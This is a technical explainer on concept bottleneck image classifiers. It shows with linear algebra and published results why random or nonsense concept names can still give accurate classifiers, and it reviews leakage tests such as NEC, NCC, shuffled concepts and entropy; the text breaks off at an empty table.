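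Random words are one way to get many different measurements of the same image features, but random numbers also work, so the words are not essential. With enough measurements, a linear layer can recover most of the information in the original features, whatever each measurement is supposed to mean.

### When the annotations reveal the class

Nonsense names can also work with very few concepts, for a different reason. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* tested random names such as "bird pizza" in VLG-CBM, the bottleneck by Srivastava, Yan and Weng. The object detector Grounding DINO marks which training images show each concept, and VLG-CBM's concept layer learns from those marks. To save computation, the detector looks for a concept only in images of the classes to which a language model has assigned that concept.

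With the random names, the classifier came close to the original network's 76.67% accuracy on CUB. On average, one or two concepts accounted for 95% of the contributions to a class's score. If "bird pizza" belongs to a single species, every image marked with it shows that species. Learning to detect "bird pizza" is then almost the same as learning to recognise the species, and the name makes no difference.

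When the detector instead checked every image for every concept, accuracy dropped substantially for both random and real names. Real names then did slightly better when only a few concepts contributed to each prediction, but random names were again competitive with ten or more.

Reducing the number of concepts therefore does not always expose nonsense. It worked for Yan and colleagues because their concept scores came from the text alone. In VLG-CBM, a single nonsense concept can identify a class because the class labels determined where the detector was applied.

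These experiments all use ordinary photographs or video frames. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* also trains classifiers on images of skin lesions, but uses random names only for birds. The supposedly meaningful concepts for skin lesions are also questionable, because the language model's list included "warm to the touch", which no image can show, and "medical report".

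## Why a linear layer can recover the image features from any concept list

Most of the bottlenecks tested with nonsense compute both the concept scores and the class scores with linear steps, which multiply numbers by fixed weights and add the results. Linear algebra shows how a list like "gsankm", "qkfns" and "foqmegkdcp" can support an accurate classifier, and roughly how long the list has to be.

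### Two linear layers make one

Let $z$ be the image vector, with $d$ numbers, and let $T$ be a matrix with one row of $d$ weights for each of the $K$ concepts. If the bottleneck uses CLIP's similarities directly, each row is the text vector of a concept, and both $z$ and the rows have length 1. In the Label-free design, the rows are learned weights. In both cases the concept scores are $a=Tz$. The final layer multiplies them by a matrix $W$, with one row per class, and adds a constant for each class:

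$$Wa+b=W(Tz)+b=(WT)z+b.$$

The product $WT$ is a single matrix with one row per class and $d$ columns, so the whole bottleneck is one linear classifier on the image features, like a linear probe. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem. Training the two layers one after the other doesn't prevent it. Normalising the concept scores doesn't either, because $W$ and $b$ can compensate for a subtracted mean and a changed scale.

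A bottleneck of this kind can never compute anything that a linear probe could not. Whether it can compute everything a linear probe can depends on $T$. Let $V$ be the weight matrix of any linear probe. The bottleneck reproduces the probe if some $W$ satisfies $WT=V$. Such a $W$ always exists if $T$ has rank $d$, meaning that $d$ of its rows are linearly independent (none of them is a weighted sum of the others). One solution is

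$$W=V(T^{\top}T)^{-1}T^{\top},$$

because multiplying it by $T$ gives $V$ again. With these weights, the bottleneck gives every image exactly the same class scores as the probe. The solution depends on the numbers in $T$ and not on what anyone calls the concepts, so any list of texts with $d$ linearly independent vectors will do.

The choice of concepts stops limiting the classifier only when the list is long enough, because $T$ needs at least $d$ rows to have rank $d$. With fewer concepts, each class's weights in $WT$ must be a weighted sum of the $K$ concept vectors, which excludes most probes. In a bottleneck with four concepts, Yan and colleagues found random phrases clearly worse than GPT-3's attributes. The two layers merge in that bottleneck too, which is a counterexample to Tapli and colleagues' argument that the model no longer depends on the concept set simply because the layers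 merge.

### An example with two nearly parallel concepts

Suppose that image vectors have only two numbers and that the two concept vectors are $(1, 0.9)$ and $(1, 1.1)$. They point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.995. The probe to reproduce has the weights $(1,-1)$, so it subtracts the second feature from the first. The concept weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must satisfy

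$$\alpha\,(1,\,0.9)+\beta\,(1,\,1.1)=(1,\,-1),$$

and the only solution is $\alpha=10.5$ and $\beta=-9.5$. For an image with the features $(0.8, 0.6)$, the concept scores are 1.34 and 1.46. The bottleneck computes $10.5\times1.34-9.5\times1.46=0.20$, and the probe computes $0.8-0.6=0.20$.

The two scores are almost equal, and the useful information is in their small difference. The final layer needs weights about ten times as large as the probe's to recover it, which causes two practical problems.

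One is sensitivity to errors in the scores. If the first score is 0.01 too high and the second 0.01 too low, the result changes by 0.20, which is as large as the correct value. With the perpendicular concept vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the same errors would change it by only 0.02.

The other drawback comes from regularisation, a penalty on large weights that many classifiers use in training. Suppose training minimises the squared distance between the reproduced weights and $(1,-1)$, plus 0.1 times the sum of the squared concept weights. The perpendicular concepts then reproduce $(0.91,-0.91)$, which is close to the target. For the nearly parallel pair, the best concept weights are 0.95 and −0.86, which reproduce only $(0.09,-0.09)$. The scores still contain the information, but the classifier uses little of it under this penalty.

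With a third concept, $(1,1)$, the weights are no longer unique. The weights 10.5, −9.5 and 0 still reproduce the probe, but so do 0, −20 and 21. Both classifiers make the same predictions, although the first concept is important in one and irrelevant in the other. This happens whenever there are more concepts than features, as in the Label-free model for ImageNet, which has 4,505 concepts for 2,048 features. Regularisation then determines which of the many equivalent sets of weights the final layer uses.

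### How similar CLIP's text vectors are

Yan and colleagues instead conjecture that random words work because the vectors of randomly drawn texts are nearly orthogonal (at right angles to one another). If they were exactly orthogonal, scores on $d$ of them would preserve an image vector perfectly, and the final layer would need no larger weights than the probe.

Measurements of CLIP do not support this. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the text vectors of 5,000 image captions and found an average cosine similarity of 0.51. Independent random directions in 512 dimensions would average 0, typically deviating by about 0.04. Goodge, Hooi and Ng (2024), in *When Text and Images Don't Mix*, found that the ten CIFAR-10 labels had an average similarity of about 0.75 to ImageNet's labels, most of which are unrelated, but only about 0.25 to images of their own class.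 All the labels were in the same template, "This is a photo of a", which probably raised the 0.75 figure.

Neither figure is for random dictionary words. But Liang and colleagues also found that the vectors cluster when the input is a random sequence of vocabulary pieces, so the vectors for random phrases are probably not orthogonal either.

The similarity comes largely from a component that all text vectors share. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, measured it for ViT-B/32, the version of CLIP that Yan and colleagues used. The average text vector was 1.03 times as long as the typical deviation from it. If the deviations of different texts were independent, two texts would have an expected similarity of

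$$\frac{1.03^2}{1.03^2+1}\approx0.51,$$

which matches the average that Liang and colleagues found for captions from the same dataset.

The conjecture's condition is also stronger than necessary, because recovery requires only linear independence. A component shared by the text vectors makes recovery a little harder. If all pairs of text vectors have the same similarity $\rho$, the part of each vector that differs from the shared component has length $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. This length is 0.70 when $\rho = 0.51$ and 0.50 when $\rho = 0.75$, so the final layer needs weights up to about twice as large as with orthogonal vectors. In the two-dimensional example, the length would be only 0.07.

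The shared component may also add almost the same amount to every image's score, which the constant $b$ can cancel. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language*, found that CLIP's image vectors vary almost entirely at right angles to the line between the average image and the average text. But the amount does vary a little. Goodge and colleagues found that some images are more similar than others to text in general, and that these differences caused errors when they used CLIP to detect images from unfamiliar classes.

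Similarity does more harm when the remaining parts of the vectors are also similar, as they probably are for phrases like "orange wings" and "lime,navy wings". Yan and colleagues say such phrases lose information because their vectors are not orthogonal. Strictly, no information is lost as long as the vectors are linearly independent, but much of it may remain only as tiny differences between scores, as in the example.

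### Fewer concepts than features

The rank argument gives no estimate of accuracy when $K$ is smaller than $d$. Srivastava and colleagues prove a result for this case, their Theorem 4.1, about a concept layer with random weights. It concerns a single class score, $f(z)=w^{\top}z+b$, from a linear probe. The bottleneck approximates this score by $\tilde f(z)=\tilde w^{\top}Rz+\tilde b$, where $R$ is the random concept layer. The theorem limits the average squared error of the best approximation:

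$$E(K)=\mathbb{E}_{R}\Big[\min_{\tilde w,\tilde b}\ \mathbb{E}_{z}\,\big|f(z)-\tilde f(z)\big|^2\Big]\ \le\
\begin{cases}\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\dfrac{K}{d}\right)\|w\|^2, & K<d,\\[2mm] 0, & K\ge d.\end{cases}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $R$ has $K$ rows and $d$ columns, and each entry is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution.
- $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and constant for the class, and $\|w\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights.
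- $\tilde w$ and $\tilde b$ are the final layer's weights and constant, with the best possible values for the given $R$.
- $\mathbb{E}_z$ is the average over images, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over random concept layers.
- $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the features, that is, their variance in the direction in which they vary most. The theorem assumes that they vary at least a little in every direction.

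The proof for $K<d$ has three main steps.

1. The constant $\tilde b$ can remove any average error. What remains is the variance of $(w-R^{\top}\tilde w)^{\top}z$, which is at most $\lambda_{\max}\|w-R^{\top}\tilde w\|^2$.
2. As $\tilde w$ varies, $R^{\top}\tilde w$ takes every value in the $K$-dimensional space spanned by the random concept vectors. The best choice matches the part of $w$ inside this space and misses the part outside it.
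3. Normal random weights favour no direction, so on average each of the $d$ dimensions has an equal share of $\|w\|^2$. The part outside the space covers $d-K$ dimensions, and its expected squared length is $(1-K/d)\|w\|^2$.

When $K\ge d$, the random matrix has rank $d$ with probability 1, so the exact solution from the rank argument applies.

With half as many concepts as features, $K=d/2$, the bound is

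$$E(d/2)\le\tfrac12\,\lambda_{\max}\|w\|^2.$$

This bound is half of what it would be with no concepts, when the final layer can only give every image the same score. If the features are uncorrelated and all have the same variance, the bound is exact, and half the variation in the class score is missing. If some directions vary much less than others, the error can be far smaller than the bound.

With several classes, the errors of the individual class scores add up. The best $\tilde w$ may contain large weights and use every concept, so the bound does not apply to a final layer limited to a few concepts per class.

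### Why 256 random phrases are enough and 64 are not

The ViT-B/32 encoder outputs 512 features. The table shows the bound, as a fraction of its value with no concepts, beside the measured accuracy for random phrases. The CUB results are from Yan and colleagues, and the CIFAR-10 results are from Wang and Paschke.

| Random concepts | Bound | Accuracy on CUB | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
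| 64 | 87.5% | Far below the larger sets | 89.78% |
| 256 | 50% | No significant loss | 92.25% |
| 512 | 0% | 64.79% | 92.63% |

The theorem matches the general pattern, since its error bound is large at 64 concepts and zero at 512, but it doesn't predict accuracy. At 256 concepts, the bound is still half its maximum, yet accuracy hardly falls on either dataset. At 64, the bound is the same for both datasets, but accuracy falls much further on CUB.

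One reason is that the theorem is about squared error. A classifier only has to give the right class the highest score, and a large error in the scores can leave their order unchanged. The theorem is also about how well the bottleneck can copy one particular probe, while in the experiments the final layer learns from labelled images and can arrive at a different classifier that works about as well.

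The image features may also vary in fewer than $d$ directions, as Schmalwasser and colleagues point out. Suppose that $z=Uy$, where $y$ has only $m$ numbers and $U$ is a fixed matrix with $m$ columns at right angles to one another. The random concept scores are then $a=RUy$. If $K\ge m$, the matrix $RU$ has rank $m$ with probability 1, and

$$z=U(RU)^{+}a,$$

where $(RU)^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which undoes the multiplication by $RU$. If the 512 features had only 200 independent directions (an invented figure), then 256 random concepts would recover them exactly. The theorem's general bound would still allow half of its original error.

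Schmalwasser and colleagues also consider features that lie on a curved surface instead of a flat one. The number of random scores needed to preserve distances between images then grows in proportion to $m$ but only with the logarithm of $d$. The final classifier may have to be non-linear to use these scores. They stress that this result depends on real features being close to such a surface, which may not hold everywhere. On CIFAR-100, they found that the original features became easier to reconstruct as the number of random scores grew.

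The theorem is also about random numbers, and the vectors of random phrases are not random in the same way. Levi and Gilboa found that CLIP's text vectors varied much more in some directions than in others. A few hundred random phrases may therefore capture more or less of the image features than the same number of Gaussian vectors, depending on whether the text vectors vary in the directions that separate the classes. With 512 phrases whose vectors are linearly independent, the uneven variation doesn't change what the classifier can represent, but it still affects how large the weights must be.

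Training may not find the linear probe even when the bottleneck can represent it. On Stanford Cars, the bottlenecks that Yan and colleagues trained on 512 random phrases and on 512 of GPT-3's attributes both fell almost five points short of the linear probe. If the vectors in each list are linearly independent, both bottlenecks could match the probe exactly, so the gap would come from the training procedure rather than the choice of concepts. CLIP's similarities usually lie in a narrow range, so the final layer needs large weights to turn small differences into confident predictions, and training may stop before the weights grow large enough.

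### Why 2,500 strings are enough for ResNet-50

The ResNet-50 in the experiment with random letters has 2,048 features, so 2,500 strings are enough for a concept layer of rank 2,048. This alone does not prove that the features could be recovered, because Tapli and colleagues trained the layer to imitate scores from the vision-language model SAIL instead of using random weights or text vectors. Those scores are linear functions of SAIL's image vector, so a linear layer that imitates them as well as possible cannot have a higher rank than the number of entries in that vector, however many strings there are.

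The linear layer only needs to recover the part of the image vector that separates the classes. A linear classifier for 100 classes uses at most 99 directions, because only the differences between class scores matter. If SAIL's image vector contains most of the information about the class, a layer that approximates hundreds of different projections of the vector will keep most of that information, whether the projections come from "gsankm" or "a red head". This would also explain why the Roman law list, which may have had far fewer than 2,048 terms, did about as well as the random strings. The linear bottleneck's accuracy is about three points below the probe's, which is consistent with the layer recovering most, but not all, of the information.

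### A non-linear concept encoder

To keep the two layers from merging, Tapli and colleagues made the concept encoder, which computes concept scores from image features, non-linear. The encoder now has two layers of its own with a ReLU between them, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training still minimises the squared difference between the encoder's scores and SAIL's. A final linear layer then learns to predict the classes from the encoder's scores.

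With this change, accuracy with random strings was roughly 25 points lower than with GPT-3's concepts on ImageNet100, and clearly lower on Places365. On both datasets, results with random strings also varied more across ten training runs.

The ReLU also lowers accuracy with meaningful concepts. To reduce this loss, Tapli and colleagues added distillation, a training method in which the final layer also learns to imitate the outputs of another classifier, here the linear probe. A separate comparison on ImageNet100 gives the effect of each change:

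| Bottleneck | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear encoder | 87.96% | 90.37% |
| Encoder with ReLU | 82.27% | 85.56% |

The ReLU lowered accuracy by 5.7 points without distillation and 4.8 with it. The bottleneck with the 25-point drop used distillation, so its accuracy with random strings must have been around 60%. Guessing among 100 classes would give 1%, so meaningless strings support a fairly accurate classifier even with the non-linear encoder.

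The formula for the new bottleneck shows why. Write $A$ and $B$ for the encoder's two weight matrices and leave out its constants. The class scores are

$$W\,B\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Az)+b=(WB)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Az)+b.$$

The final layer still merges with the second half of the encoder to form a linear classifier on the ReLU outputs. The rank argument applies to these outputs as it did to the image features, so with enough independent concepts, the final layer can recover the outputs whatever the concepts are called. The ReLU prevents the whole network from reducing to a linear probe on $z$, but it doesn't force the class scores to depend on what the concepts mean.

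A non-linear function can also preserve information. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that random scores still allow exact recovery of the image features after an invertible function such as tanh, if the final classifier can undo that function. A linear final layer cannot undo it exactly, and ReLU is not invertible, so their result is consistent with the 25-point drop. But it means that a drop in accuracy has to come from the particular encoder and its training.

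The drop could occur because the classifier needs concepts that really describe the images, as Tapli and colleagues conclude, or because SAIL's scores for random strings are harder for the encoder to imitate. A score for "a red head" should follow a visible property that ResNet-50 also detects, while a score for "qkfns" may depend on a mixture of small effects, some specific to SAIL. An encoder trained on thousands of such scores could learn less useful intermediate features, and the final layer cannot restore what the encoder has lost. The larger variation between training runs fits the second explanation.

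Yan and colleagues got high accuracy with random phrases, using a bottleneck with no encoder that needed to imitate the scores. This also suggests that much of the loss in the non-linear bottleneck may occur during imitation, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the matter. A better test would report the encoder's error for each concept list, or use unrelated concepts whose scores are as easy to imitate as those of the relevant ones. The published comparison for the non-linear encoder uses only GPT-3's concepts and random strings, without the Roman law terms.

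Even if the second explanation is right, the non-linear encoder could be useful for detecting bad concept lists. But a high accuracy would then show that the scores are easy to predict and informative about the class, which can be true even if they don't match the concept names. Distillation makes this harder to judge because it trains the final layer to imitate the linear probe that the ReLU was meant to keep the bottleneck from becoming. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that leakage remains an open question for their distilled models. They write that the highest-scoring concepts look relevant, but that further work must establish how the models use them and whether the scores also carry class information beyond the listed concepts.

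## Tests that separate meaningful concepts from nonsense

A linear bottleneck with enough concepts can be accurate whatever the concepts are called, so testing whether the names matter requires a measure that scores real concepts higher than nonsense. Researchers have proposed several, but each can mislead under some conditions.

### Few concepts per class

Theorem 4.1 implies that an untrained random layer needs many concepts to imitate a linear probe. Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare bottlenecks at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for a class:

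$$\mathrm{NEC}(W)=\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf 1\big[W_{c,k}\neq 0\big].$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, $K$ is the number of concepts, and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For example, a classifier might have the concepts "a grid pattern", "maple syrup", "feathers" and "a smooth surface", with weights 5, 3, −2 and 0 for waffle and 0, 3, 0 and 4 for pancake. The NEC counts every nonzero weight equally, whatever its size, so waffle uses three concepts, pancake uses two, and the NEC is the average, 2.5.

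Srivastava and colleagues reach a chosen NEC by training the final layer under a penalty so strong that almost all its weights are zero, then relaxing the penalty in steps. They take the version closest to the target and delete its smallest weights until it matches the target exactly. Their main target is an NEC of five, which is few enough concepts for a person to read.

The limit has to apply during training. Keeping only the five largest weights per class in finished CUB models changed 49% of the Label-free model's predictions and 81% of LaBo's. A list of the top five concepts from these models therefore omits much of what determines the prediction. The same cut changed only 0.12% of predictions in a model already trained at an NEC of five, because it had few other weights to remove.

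That model was VLG-CBM, which Srivastava and colleagues introduced in the same paper as NEC. Its detector, Grounding DINO, marks a concept as present in a training image if it draws a box around the concept with a confidence above 0.15. VLG-CBM drops concepts that never get a box, which should remove invisible ones such as "loud music".

The table gives accuracy in per cent at an NEC of five, with CLIP's ResNet-50 as the image network. The untrained random layer had 1,024 scores for the two CIFAR datasets, 512 for CUB and 4,096 for ImageNet.

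| Concept layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained random layer | 67.55 | 29.52 | 18.04 | 25.37 |
| Yan and colleagues | 53.72 | 14.64 | 3.77 | 3.63 |
| LaBo | 78.69 | 44.82 | 24.27 | 41.97 |
| Label-free | 84.05 | 56.52 | 52.88 | 31.35 |
| VLG-CBM | 88.55 | 65.73 | 59.74 | 60.38 |

The limit separates the random layer from the other models most clearly on ImageNet, where its accuracy is 35 points below the Label-free model's and 42 below VLG-CBM's. Averaged over six limits from 5 to 30, its accuracy rises to 39.63%, compared with 62.24% for the Label-free model and 62.70% for VLG-CBM. The separation is less clear on the other datasets. Five random scores per class still give 67.55% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and on CUB the random layer is only six points behind the Label-free model. A high accuracy at an NEC of five is therefore hard to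 interpret without the random layer's result on the same dataset.

The bottleneck by Yan and colleagues did worse than the random layer on all four datasets because of how it meets the NEC limit. Its final layer uses every concept for every class, so an NEC of five leaves it with five concepts in total. The random layer could use a different five out of 512 for each bird species. NEC measures how many concepts a class uses but not how many were available, even though a longer list gives more choice.

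*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) proposes a related test, which removes the concepts that contribute most. In a model with leakage, accuracy should fall slowly because the remaining scores still carry information about the class. A dummy model with purely random concepts still reached about 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 90% on a flower dataset after losing the top 10% of its concepts. But accuracy would also fall slowly with a sensible list that contained several phrases for the same thing, such as yellow petals.

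### When the image network already knows the classes

When the image features came from a ResNet-18 instead of CLIP, the random layer reached 68.91% accuracy on CUB with NEC fixed at five concepts per class, while the Label-free model reached only 53.51%. Taken at face value, this odd result would mean that random numbers are better concepts than GPT-3's descriptions of birds.

This is probably because the image network had already learned the classes. Srivastava and colleagues say in an appendix that they used a ResNet-18 trained on CUB, and Oikarinen and colleagues, whose setup they follow, describe the network the same way. Without a bottleneck, this network classifies the 200 species with 76.70% accuracy.

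Such training tends to group the features of each species together and separate different species. If each species forms a tight cluster, a random score arranges the 200 clusters along a line, with one species at each end. A single weight can then favour the species at either end over all the others. The 512 random scores have 1,024 end positions, or about five per species, which matches the number of concepts the limit allows. Real clusters overlap, and some species will get fewer end positions than others, but this count may explain why five random scores can be enough.

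Results on other datasets fit this explanation. The next table compares the random layer's accuracy at an NEC of five with the accuracy Oikarinen and colleagues report for the same type of network without a bottleneck.

| Dataset | Image network | Random layer | No bottleneck | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | ResNet-18 trained on CUB | 68.91 | 76.70 | 90% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 41.49 | 76.13 | 54% |
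| Places365 | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 17.57 | 48.56 | 36% |

The random layer keeps the smallest share of accuracy on Places365, the only dataset here whose classes the network had not learned. The datasets also differ in their number of classes, so comparing image networks on the same dataset is cleaner. Replacing CLIP with a network trained on the dataset's classes raised the random layer's accuracy from 18.04% to 41.49% on ImageNet and from 25.37% to 68.91% on CUB.

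This explains the random layer's high score but not the Label-free model's low one. One probable cause is that Oikarinen and colleagues used only 211 concepts for CUB, while the random layer used 512. Another is that the Label-free concept layer is trained to imitate CLIP, which is worse at recognising bird species than the ResNet-18. On ImageNet, where the two lists have similar lengths (4,505 and 4,096), the Label-free model scored 19 points higher than the random layer.

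The Label-free model does much better on CUB with its usual 25 to 35 weights per class, reaching 74.31%. But Oikarinen and colleagues measured 75.96% for an equally sparse layer attached directly to the network's own features, which have no names. Accuracy at a fixed NEC shows how well a few scores separate the classes, and both meaningful concepts and unnamed features from a network trained on those classes can separate them well.

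### Random names in VLG-CBM

VLG-CBM has the highest accuracy in every comparison at an NEC of five where the table or text reports its result. Yet its accuracy hardly depends on its concept names. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis and colleagues came close to the original network's accuracy with names such as "bird pizza", using an average of about 1.5 concepts per prediction.

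The class labels enter through the annotation. Let $A_k$ be the set of classes for which the language model listed concept $k$, and let $y$ be the true class of image $x$. VLG-CBM's mark for the concept is

$$o_k(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y\in A_k \text{ and the detector finds concept } k \text{ in } x,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Every image with a positive mark therefore belongs to a class in $A_k$, however absurd the name and however poor the detector.

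CUB has 5,994 training images, about 30 per species. Suppose "bird pizza" belongs only to the painted bunting, and the detector accepts it in 24 of that bird's 30 images (an invented figure). The detector never checks the other 5,964 images, which all count as negative. The concept layer can best reproduce these labels by recognising painted buntings. If the detector checked every image, it might accept "bird pizza" in 80% of them, and the label would reveal almost nothing about the species.

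Srivastava and colleagues compared the detector with human labels for CUB's attributes. At their threshold, it found 97% of the attributes that people had marked as present, and 72% of its positive marks were correct. These figures alone do not rule out a detector that accepts nearly everything. Such a detector would find almost every attribute, and its share of correct marks would equal how common the attributes are in the images it checks.

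A low NEC cannot reveal this kind of leakage, because a concept that is nearly a class detector needs only one weight. In the published CUB results, VLG-CBM reached 75.79% at an NEC of five and averaged 75.82% over the six limits, so more concepts brought almost no gain. This could be a sign of leakage, but excellent concepts could also produce it, so only the test with replaced names can distinguish the two.

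De Santis and colleagues then had the detector check every image for every concept. They also tested their own model, M-CBM, which takes its concepts from the image network by training a sparse autoencoder. This second network represents the image features with many units, only a few of which are active for any one image. GPT-4.1 names each unit based on the images that activate it most, then labels the concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images from a mix of classes. These labels are used to train the concept layer.

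The table gives accuracy on CUB with real names. The figures for the original VLG-CBM come from Srivastava and colleagues, who limited NEC. For the others, De Santis and colleagues limited a related measure, the number of contributing concepts (NCC).

| Model | Limit of 5 | Average of six limits, 5 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM, checking only the assigned classes | 75.79 | 75.82 |
| VLG-CBM, checking all images | 69.12 | 72.25 |
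| M-CBM | 73.70 | 74.18 |
| Label-free | 58.08 | 71.09 |
| Original network, no bottleneck | 76.67 | 76.67 |

Checking all images substantially lowers VLG-CBM's accuracy with both random and real names, and real names then have only a small lead over random ones when few concepts contribute. With random names, M-CBM performs about as well as this version of VLG-CBM, so its real concepts have a larger lead, at least when three to five concepts contribute. The lead disappears once about ten concepts contribute.

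Some of M-CBM's lead over random names such as "bird pizza" may come from example images rather than from the concept names. When GPT-4.1 marks a real concept, it also receives 25 example images that strongly activate the corresponding unit. De Santis and colleagues left these images out for random names because they would have revealed the original concept. In a separate check against CUB's human labels, such examples raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 65.91% to 69.46%.

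The small lead of real names over random ones in VLG-CBM is also hard to interpret, because its concept layer barely learns the detector's marks when the detector checks all images. De Santis and colleagues measured how often the layer scores an image with a positive mark above one with a negative mark. Chance would be 50%, and the average was 62% for this version and 90% for M-CBM. If the marks for real concepts are this hard to predict, the small lead may reflect the detector as much as the concepts.

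### Counting contributions instead of weights

De Santis and colleagues introduced NCC because NEC restricts the whole vocabulary when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of five allows at most 15 concepts in total. This may be too few if images of the same class look very different, such as those of whole and peeled pineapples.

NCC therefore counts concepts for each decision. Let $a_k^{(i)}$ be the standardised score of concept $k$ for image $i$. Its absolute contribution to class $c$ is

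$$u_{c,k}^{(i)}=\big|W_{c,k}\,a_k^{(i)}\big|.$$

Sort the contributions to a class from largest to smallest and write $u_{c,(s)}^{(i)}$ for the one in position $s$. For $N$ images and a chosen share $\tau$ of the total,

$$\mathrm{NCC}_\tau=\frac{1}{NC}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\min\Big\{m:\ \sum_{s=1}^{m}u_{c,(s)}^{(i)}\ \ge\ \tau\sum_{k=1}^{K}u_{c,k}^{(i)}\Big\}.$$

The experiments use $\tau=0.95$. If four concepts contribute 4.0, 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02 to the class waffle, the total is 5.0 and the threshold is 4.75. The first two contributions add up to 4.9, so the count for this image and class is two, whereas NEC would count all four weights. With $\tau=1$, the two measures are equal as long as no concept with a non-zero weight has a score of zero.

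In practice, NCC is slightly more lenient. On CUB, M-CBM used 271 concepts and reached 73.70% accuracy at an NCC of five, compared with 253 concepts and 72.54% at an NEC of five. The difference was larger on a set of skin-lesion images with only seven classes, where M-CBM used 47 concepts and reached 72.75% with NCC, compared with 29 concepts and 69.38% with NEC.

Even when NCC is low, the remaining 5% may be spread over hundreds of concepts and can determine which class wins a close decision. The measure also averages over all classes, including those that were implausible for the image. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that limiting NCC does not eliminate leakage, since bottlenecks with random names are still far more accurate than guessing.

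### Shuffled concept scores

In another test, Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave each training image the full set of concept labels from another image, chosen at random, and retrained the classifier. This preserves how often each concept occurs and which concepts occur together, but the labels no longer carry any information about the image or its class. A classifier that relies only on the concepts should then do no better than guessing.

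Park tested four designs. A hard bottleneck passes only a yes or no for each concept to the final layer. Park's own latent-class model also uses yes-or-no concepts but accounts for the tendency of some to occur together. The stochastic bottleneck accounts for this in a different way. The Label-free model passes continuous scores. The results below are for CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 1% accuracy.

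| Model | Accuracy with shuffled concepts (%) |
|---|---|
| Latent-class bottleneck | 1.0 |
| Hard bottleneck | 1.0 |
| Stochastic bottleneck | 5.0 |
| Label-free | 65.3 |

Shuffling the concept scores did not noticeably reduce the Label-free model's accuracy. In a related experiment, Park reports 64.8% accuracy for the model with intact scores. On CIFAR-10, the model was also almost as accurate with shuffled scores as with intact ones.

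The difference arises because the two designs pass different information to the classifier. When the labels are unrelated to the images, the best prediction for a concept is its overall frequency. A hard bottleneck then predicts the same probabilities for every image, so a yes or no drawn from them contains no information about the class. The Label-free concept layer starts from random weights and stops training when agreement with the target scores on held-out images begins to fall. Since there is nothing to learn from shuffled scores, training probably ended early and left the layer close to its random starting state. CIFAR-100 has 892 concepts in this experiment, so Theorem 4.1 would lead one to expect high accuracy from such a layer.

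The published Label-free method, however, would not have produced this classifier. It normally deletes every concept whose learned scores have a similarity below 0.45 to CLIP's scores on held-out images. Park switched this filter off because it would have removed all the concepts. The result shows that accuracy does not reveal whether the concept layer has learned anything, but the filter is a safeguard against this failure.

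That filter may not screen out random strings. A shuffled score has no connection to the image, but CLIP's similarity score for "gsankm" depends on the image, so a concept layer can learn to imitate it. The shuffling test has the same limitation. If someone built a hard bottleneck from CLIP's yes-or-no labels for 892 random strings, shuffling those labels should also reduce it to guessing. Passing the test is evidence that a design does not leak, but not that its concepts are meaningful.

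Park also replaced predicted concepts with their correct values, which should help a classifier that uses the concepts as intended. On CIFAR-100, correcting 50 concepts in random order raised the hard bottleneck's accuracy from 62.0% to 64.0% and lowered the Label-free model's from 64.8% to 61.2%. The comparison puts continuous scores at a disadvantage, because a corrected concept in the Label-free model gets the average score of the training images with the same yes-or-no label and so also loses legitimate detail, such as how red a bird's head is. The CIFAR-100 concept labels treated as correct also came from CLIP.

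Other researchers measure leakage without retraining by comparing predicted concepts with true ones. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports how much more information a predicted concept carries about the class than its true value does. The excess was 0.052 for a standard bottleneck and 0.108 for ProbCBM, a probabilistic variant. An energy-based model scored only 0.002, but it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts. A classifier can therefore look free of leakage because it bypasses the concepts. The measure also requires true concept values, which label-free bottlenecks do not have.

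### The entropy of concept scores before training

Tapli and colleagues use a four-step measure to test the concept list before anyone trains a bottleneck. They expect a few concepts in a good list to fit an image much better than the rest, but none to stand out this way in a meaningless list.

1. A vision-language model computes the similarity between an image and every concept on the list.
2. Tapli and colleagues standardise the similarities, using their mean and standard deviation over the training images, and keep the image's 100 highest scores $a_1,\dots,a_{100}$.
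3. The softmax function turns these scores into positive shares that add up to 1: $p_k=e^{a_k}/\sum_j e^{a_j}$.
4. The entropy $H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$ measures how evenly the shares are spread, and the result is its average over all images.

The entropy $H$ ranges from close to 0, when one concept has nearly the whole share, to a maximum of $\ln 100\approx4.61$, when all 100 shares are equal. The value $e^H$ is easier to picture because it is the number of equally strong concepts that would give the same entropy.

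With the vision-language model SAIL, the relevant concepts for ImageNet100 had an entropy of 3.66, the Roman law terms 4.50 and the random strings 4.57. These entropies correspond to about 39, 90 and 96 equally strong concepts. The next table adds results for the other datasets and for CLIP. GPT-3 generated the relevant concepts for ImageNet100 and Places365, while those for CUB are attributes created by people.

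| Concept list | ImageNet100, SAIL | CUB, SAIL | Places365, SAIL | ImageNet100, CLIP | CUB, CLIP | Places365, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
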